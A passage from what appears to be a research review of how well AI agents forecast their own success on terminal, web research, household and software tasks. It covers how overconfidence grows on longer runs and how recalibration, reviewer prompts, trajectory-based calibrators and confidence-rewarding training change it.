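These are single pairs of models from different developers, so they are weak evidence about the effect of greater ability in general. Gemini's forecasts also separated successful from failed runs significantly better than the step number did, although the step number was no better than guessing on such short runs.

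### Better work or better forecasts?

The results in *Blind Spots* let us separate changes in forecasts from changes in success. Three models attempted two sets of terminal tasks, TBLite and the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1. GLM-5.2 is a frontier model with open weights, Qwen3.5-9B is a small model, and Tmax-9B is Qwen3.5-9B with further training for terminal work. The average forecasts in the table are calculated from the other two figures.

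| Tasks | Model | Success rate | Signed gap | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TBLite | GLM-5.2 | 73% | +0.13 | 86% |
| TBLite | Tmax-9B | 55% | +0.22 | 77% |
| TBLite | Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | +0.38 | 80% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GLM-5.2 | 62% | +0.15 | 77% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Tmax-9B | 32% | +0.24 | 56% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Qwen3.5-9B | 22% | +0.41 | 63% |

On TBLite, GLM's gap was 25 points smaller than Qwen's. GLM's forecasts were six points higher, so its gap was smaller only because it succeeded more often. In an extreme case, the Terminal-Bench task token-auth-websocket, both models forecast an 88% chance of success, but GLM solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen in none.

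The comparison between the two small models is more encouraging. On both sets of tasks, Tmax succeeded more often than Qwen and made lower forecasts. Tmax's gap on Terminal-Bench was also smaller than Qwen's on TBLite, even though Tmax succeeded less often on Terminal-Bench than Qwen did on TBLite. A higher success rate therefore can't fully explain the smaller gap. However, the two sets contain different tasks, and Tmax may have made lower forecasts on the harder ones because they looked hard.

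All three models lowered their forecasts on the harder set, but by slightly less than their success rates fell, so their gaps grew by two or three points. GLM's forecasts had the best Brier score on TBLite, 0.21, but by this measure they were no better than forecasting its average success rate of 73% for every task, which would have scored about 0.20 or better. GLM would have needed to know that average in advance.

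### Trends across releases

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* makes the broadest comparison over time, covering 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each agent rated its confidence after finishing a task. Calibration, or how closely confidence matches the actual success rate, improved noticeably in recent models, most of all in Claude models. But recent models were not consistently better at telling which tasks they had failed. This ability generally improved on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

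The size of the remaining gap also depended on the tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model consistently underconfident on GAIA, yet all 15 models were severely overconfident on τ-bench.

Mistakes in a benchmark can hide improvement in stronger models. Earlier work found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, and calibration looked much better without those tasks. A wrong answer key can count a correct result as a failure. If this happens on 10% of tasks, an agent that solves 90% of tasks and always forecasts 90% will appear to succeed 81% of the time, a gap of +0.09. For an agent that solves 30% and forecasts 30%, the same errors create a gap of only +0.03.

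Models that succeed almost every time can still judge their own success poorly. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, on 39 tasks that involve reproducing a scientific paper's results by rerunning its code. The agents succeeded in 93% of runs, but their confidence afterwards averaged 32%, so they were underconfident by 61 percentage points. No model's confidence clearly distinguished its successes from its failures better than chance, though the estimates are rough because there were so few failures.

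Agents were less confident when more of their commands had produced errors, but the number of errors was unrelated to success, and agents often fixed them. Across a wider set of agents in the same study, when an agent diagnosed a problem and fixed it directly, the run succeeded 95% of the time. The wording of the question about confidence may also have contributed. Nadgir and colleagues adopted their measures from the study of 15 models, whose prompts told agents to consider whether they had run into errors. If they used similar prompts, they may have drawn the agents' attention to problems that no longer mattered.

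The models can be underconfident on these tasks and still be overconfident elsewhere. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, where success was much rarer, GPT-5.2-Codex greatly overrated its own finished patches.

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, on 41 questions about financial documents. The questions' designers say they required two to five linked look-ups. When given only the relevant documents, all six models answered every two-look-up question correctly, but only 55% to 86% of the five-look-up questions. Sánchez reports that the models stated the same confidence whether right or wrong. If their confidence was also the same on short and long questions, their gaps were 14 to 45 points higher on the long ones.

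That would be a large effect of length in some of the strongest models available, but only seven questions required five look-ups, and they may have been harder in other ways. Sánchez also found that two of the 41 questions were defective and that some conclusions depended on how the answers were graded.

A model can seem well calibrated on easy material. On a separate quiz about charts, with at most two look-ups per question, Sol's average confidence was 98% and it got 97% of the questions right. It got only 83% of the document questions right in the easier condition, so 98% confidence there would have been 15 points too high.

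### Larger models on long searches

Li and colleagues compared five open-weight models on web research tasks averaging 32 steps per run on BrowseComp and 21 on its Chinese counterpart. The table shows how well each model's confidence at the last step separated correct from incorrect runs.

| Model | Parameters | AUROC, BrowseComp | AUROC, Chinese version | AUROC, Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
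| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 billion | 0.921 | 0.867 | 0.801 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 122 billion | 0.904 | 0.864 | 0.763 |
| GLM-4.7 | 355 billion | 0.915 | 0.854 | 0.744 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 671 billion | 0.906 | 0.860 | 0.862 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 0.794 | 0.816 | 0.790 |

Ranking did not improve with model size. The largest model, Kimi, had the lowest AUROC on both sets of web research questions, and the smallest had the highest. But size is only a rough guide to strength, because the four larger models use only part of their parameters for each token. Qwen3.5-122B uses 10 billion, fewer than the smaller Qwen model. Li and colleagues reported calibration only for all five models combined, so their results don't show whether the stronger ones were less overconfident.

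### Comparisons that hold length or success fixed

Most of these studies hold task length fixed by giving every model the same tasks, but few of the tasks are long. The time limits were 10 minutes on GAIA and 5 on τ-bench. The household tasks allowed up to 50 steps, but Lin and colleagues tested only two small models on them. Barkan and colleagues collected forecasts on software issues from more models and over longer runs, but only the weakest model became much less overconfident as it worked. None of these studies reports separately for stronger and weaker models how the gap changes with the time a human would need for the task.

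Only the contract experiment holds the success rate constant across models, and its tasks take a single step. The comparison between Tmax and Qwen comes close to doing this for longer tasks, but it uses two different benchmarks.

A better test would match the tasks to each agent's ability. Researchers could give an older agent with a one-hour horizon tasks of about an hour, and a newer agent with an eight-hour horizon tasks of about eight hours. They would select the tasks using a separate set of attempts, so that both agents succeed half the time overall. If both forecast 80%, the newer agent is no better calibrated at the limit of its ability. If the newer agent forecasts 60%, its gap is +0.10 instead of +0.30, and the improvement must come from its forecasts. Researchers would still need to compare AUROC to see whether its ranking also improved.

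## Whether prompting, recalibration and training remove the effect

Attempts to correct overconfidence also provide evidence about its cause. If one correction worked at every step and on tasks of every length, length would not help predict success once the agent's forecast was known. Runs with a corrected forecast of 60% would succeed 60% of the time, whether the forecast was made at step 2 or step 40.

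If the correction fails late in a run, either the agent has grown too optimistic or the runs that were going well have already finished, leaving those that were going worse. In the second case, the forecasts may not have changed, and a correction based only on them could not treat late steps differently from early ones.

### One correction for every step

Recalibration replaces each stated probability with the success rate that followed it in earlier runs. If forecasts of 90% came true 60% of the time, 90% becomes 60%. Lin and colleagues fitted a single map from stated to recalibrated probabilities, using HotpotQA forecasts from all steps, and tested it on separate runs. They used isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting map that never puts a lower forecast above a higher one.

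The late gaps, which had been between +0.28 and +0.32, hardly improved, even though the pooled ECE fell from 0.125 to a nearly perfect 0.028.

| Step | Change in mean forecast | Signed gap after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.094 | −0.072 |
| 2 | −0.002 | −0.027 |
| 3 | −0.149 | +0.014 |
| 4 | −0.015 | +0.263 |
| 5 | +0.033 | +0.316 |
| 6 | +0.094 | +0.414 |

The original forecasts averaged 63% at step 2 and 62% at step 4, but the success rates were 66% and 35%. A recalibration map whose only input is the forecast cannot correct both. The map mostly fitted the first three steps, which supplied 855 of the 954 forecasts. Low forecasts had usually been too low earlier in the run, so the map raised the forecasts at steps 5 and 6, which were already too high.

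Recalibration needs few labelled runs. With 25, expected calibration error (ECE) fell in about three quarters of tests, and with 200 it almost always fell. More labels did not improve how well confidence scores ranked the runs.

Given enough runs, fitting a separate recalibration map for each step would bring the average gap between confidence and success rate near zero at every step. That would help a live monitor, but it wouldn't show whether the agent had become more optimistic or the runs likely to succeed had already ended, because it would correct the gap equally well in either case.

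### Calibrated forecasts that barely rank runs

On ALFWorld's household tasks, the same kind of correction reduced Qwen3.5-9B's ECE from 0.209 to 0.008. Its AUROC rose only from 0.533 to 0.549, so the corrected forecasts were still little help in choosing which runs to stop.

Llama-3.1-8B is the extreme case, with its ECE falling from 0.650 to less than 0.001 and its AUROC ending at 0.498. Before recalibration, its higher forecasts tended to come from failed runs. Isotonic regression cannot reverse the order of forecasts, so it gave nearly all of them the same value, 11%, which was the share of forecasts that came from successful runs. ECE does not measure this loss of information. Raghu and colleagues prove that replacing each forecast with the average true chance of success in its group leaves ECE at zero, even if the group mixes promising runs with hopeless ones.

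A flat forecast of 11% also helps explain why Llama's gap grew. At step 1, 32% of runs would go on to succeed, so the forecast is about 21 points too low. After step 40 almost none would, so it is about 11 points too high. The gap still grows by roughly 30 points, entirely because of which runs remain. The original gap grew by 53 points. Llama's rising forecasts account for the other 20 or so, and recalibration removed only that smaller part.

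### Telling the reviewer to find bugs

Kaddour and colleagues told agents reviewing finished patches to look for bugs, edge cases and gaps before forecasting whether the patch would succeed. In one task, an agent had to make a missing book identifier available in OpenLibrary's search results. The standard reviewer saw a plausible one-line change and gave it an 85% chance of success, but the patch failed. The bug-finding reviewer had given it a 25% chance after noticing that another function would still leave the identifier out.

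Lowering forecasts improves calibration whenever an agent is overconfident, even if the reviewer has found no faults. The researchers therefore compared how much the new prompt lowered forecasts on successful and failed runs. If the prompt helped reviewers find real faults, it should lower forecasts more on the failed runs.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, standard review | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
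| ECE, bug-finding review | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| Fall in forecast, successful runs | 11 points | 5 points | 8 points |
| Fall in forecast, failed runs | 12 points | 18 points | 16 points |
| Change in AUROC | 0.58 to 0.55 | 0.51 to 0.57 | 0.55 to 0.64 |

For GPT, the prompt did little more than lower every forecast. Platt scaling, a recalibration method that fits an S-shaped curve, reduced the ECE of the standard reviews to 0.01, compared with 0.30 with the prompt. The results for Gemini and Claude suggest that their reviewers found real faults, but neither difference between successful and failed runs is statistically significant (p = 0.18 and 0.09).

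The bug-finding forecasts were still less accurate than always forecasting each model's average success rate. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, were 0.31 for GPT, 0.51 for Gemini and 0.26 for Claude, while the constant forecasts would have scored about 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20. Each bug-finding review also cost $0.52, compared with $0.23 for a standard review.

Kaddour's team did not report the prompt's effect by task length, but the size of the falls suggests that most of the difference between short and long tasks would remain. An agent that always forecasts 80% and succeeds on 70% of short tasks and 30% of long ones has gaps of +0.10 and +0.50. Lowering every forecast by 12 points would reduce both gaps equally, to −0.02 and +0.38. If forecasts instead fell by 8 points on successes and 16 on failures, as Claude's did, the gaps would be about zero and +0.36. Long tasks would benefit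 slightly more because more of them fail.

### A calibrator that reads the whole run

Holistic Trajectory Calibration, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in January 2026, ignores the agent's stated confidence. It calculates 48 features from the record of a finished run, most of them from the probabilities the model assigned to its own text. They describe how these probabilities changed between steps, how much they varied within a step, and what they were at the start and end. Five features describe the shape of the run, including the number of steps and the average amount of text per step. A linear model turns the features into a forecast:

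forecast = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of 48 features, and w and b are weights fitted to runs with known outcomes. One version of the method drops the less useful features. The table compares that version with the average token probability in the agent's last step.

| Benchmark | Source of the forecast | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE | Last-step token probabilities | 0.686 | 0.561 | 0.604 |
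| HLE | Calibrator trained on HLE | 0.031 | 0.090 | 0.644 |
| HLE | Calibrator trained on MMLU-Pro | 0.504 | 0.349 | 0.645 |
| GAIA | Last-step token probabilities | 0.382 | 0.375 | 0.607 |
| GAIA | Calibrator trained on GAIA | 0.142 | 0.233 | 0.686 |
| GAIA | Calibrator trained on seven other benchmarks | 0.118 | 0.245 | 0.647 |

Calibration on HLE improved greatly, but ranking barely did. The calibrator trained on MMLU-Pro, a set of easier exam questions, shows why. It ranked HLE runs just as well as the one trained on HLE, but its ECE was 0.504, mainly because it didn't account for agents usually failing on HLE. An agent that succeeded on 10% of questions and always forecast 10% would match the best Brier score in the table, 0.090.

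The GAIA results are more encouraging, because the best-calibrated forecasts came from a calibrator trained without any GAIA runs. Its training data covered both easy and very hard benchmarks, which may have kept it from learning a single success rate.

Run length was quite informative, but other features provided much the same information. On 3,446 runs from the seven other benchmarks, the five features describing the run's shape had an AUROC of 0.783 by themselves. All 48 features together reached 0.843, and the other 43 reached 0.842 without those five. The pooled AUROC was higher than the AUROC on any single benchmark, so some of this performance came from telling benchmarks apart.

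In *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026), raw token probabilities became less well calibrated as forecasts of the final answer as reasoning went on. Their expected calibration error rose from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth. That experiment covered written reasoning without tools, and the error was not necessarily overconfidence. Zhang's team did not break down its calibration results by run length, so it is unclear whether the 48 features prevent calibration from worsening as agent runs get longer.

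### Training can raise or lower confidence

Reinforcement learning that rewards a model only for success can make overconfidence worse. *The Confidence Dichotomy* compared three versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA questions that all three got wrong. Average confidence was 86% without tools, 91% with a search tool, and 97% after training to use the tool. On competition maths with a code interpreter, confidence fell instead, from 97% to 87% on one set of problems. The effect of training therefore depended on the kind of tool and feedback.

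The researchers then rewarded search agents for both correct final answers and accurate confidence in them, which reduced ECE by up to 68% and raised AUROC by up to 17%. They had to balance the two rewards carefully. With a simple Brier penalty, a model that reports 0% confidence gets the same reward whether its answer is right or wrong, so it may have too little incentive to improve its answers.

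Hathidara extended this kind of training to the forecast at every step. The agent attempted each task six times, and the outcome of each attempt became the label for all of its steps. The reward for a forecast was:

r = w₁[1 − (c − Y)²] + w₂ · 4c(1 − c) + 0.2e

Here c is the forecast, Y is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed, and e is 1 if the agent wrote the forecast in the right format. The first term is a Brier reward, which is highest on average when the forecast equals the true chance of success. The second term keeps forecasts away from 0% and 100%. A separate part of the training signal rewarded success on the task.

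The second term can favor inaccurate forecasts. With the weights used on ALFWorld, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.1, the best-rewarded forecast is (p + 0.2)/1.4, where p is the true chance of success. An agent certain to fail would therefore earn the most reward by forecasting a 14% chance of success. This could explain much of the overconfidence that remained with this reward. Two of the four versions Hathidara tested instead rewarded forecasts for differing from the average for the same task.

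### What the trained agent learned

Across the four versions, ECE on ALFWorld fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, with no clear loss of task success. A control agent that Hathidara trained only to use the right format did not improve. But most attempts fail, and failed attempts contribute many more steps, so an agent can greatly lower its ECE by forecasting a low chance of success at every step. The trained agents' Brier scores over all steps were 0.044 to 0.054, about what an agent would score by always forecasting the average success rate.

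The results for early and later steps show how little the trained agents adjusted for length.

| | First three steps | All steps |
|---|---|---|
| Mean forecast, untrained agent | 48% | 48% |
| Mean forecast, four trained versions | 10–19% | 8–16% |
| Share of steps from successful attempts | 19–20% | 5–6% |

Training removed most of the agents' overconfidence but only slightly reduced its growth. The trained agents' forecasts were only two or three points lower over all steps than over the first three steps, although their success rate was about 14 points lower. The gap between forecasts and success rate therefore still grew by about 12 points, compared with 14 before training.

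The agents got better at recognising which tasks they would fail. AUROC over the first three steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, and at the very first step, before the environment had responded, it rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. But none of the four versions got measurably better at telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task, which Hathidara had chosen in advance as the main test. Only 15 to 20 tasks had both successful and failed attempts in each version, so the test could have missed a modest improvement.

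One possible exception is TextWorld, where training raised AUROC between attempts at the same task by 0.07 in the first three steps (95% interval 0.01 to 0.13), but not over whole runs. Even with that gain, AUROC in those steps was only 0.51. Hathidara could not rule out that part of the gain came from the agent giving forecasts in the right format more often.

Training on recorded runs gave stronger evidence that the forecasts contained information beyond length. After Hathidara removed the part predictable from step number and output length, the trained forecasts had AUROCs of 0.63 on ALFWorld, 0.68 on TextWorld and 0.81 on WebShop, whereas the untrained ones had been close to chance. However, each task had only one recorded run, so the improvement may again have come from recognising hard tasks.

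### From short tasks to longer ones

Lin's team reported corrected gaps at each step, but only for HotpotQA, where runs had at most six steps. Hathidara separated the first three steps from the whole run. Neither grouped the corrected forecasts by the length of the task itself, measured, for example, by the time a human would need.

The models in both studies were also small or old by the standards of late 2026. The recalibration experiments used models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Hathidara's main results came from a 7-billion-parameter model trained once with each version of the reward. A 14-billion-parameter model's AUROC rose by 0.03, which could have been chance. Stronger models might improve more with the same reward, especially if they already detect their mistakes but do not lower their forecasts enough.

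A more useful test would be to fit a correction, or train an agent, on tasks that take a human up to an hour, then apply it unchanged to eight-hour tasks. Developers can easily check many short runs, so they would most like to use a correction this way. This could fail, because the HLE results show that a calibrator fitted on tasks where agents usually succeed can greatly overestimate how many runs will succeed, even if it still ranks them as well as before.
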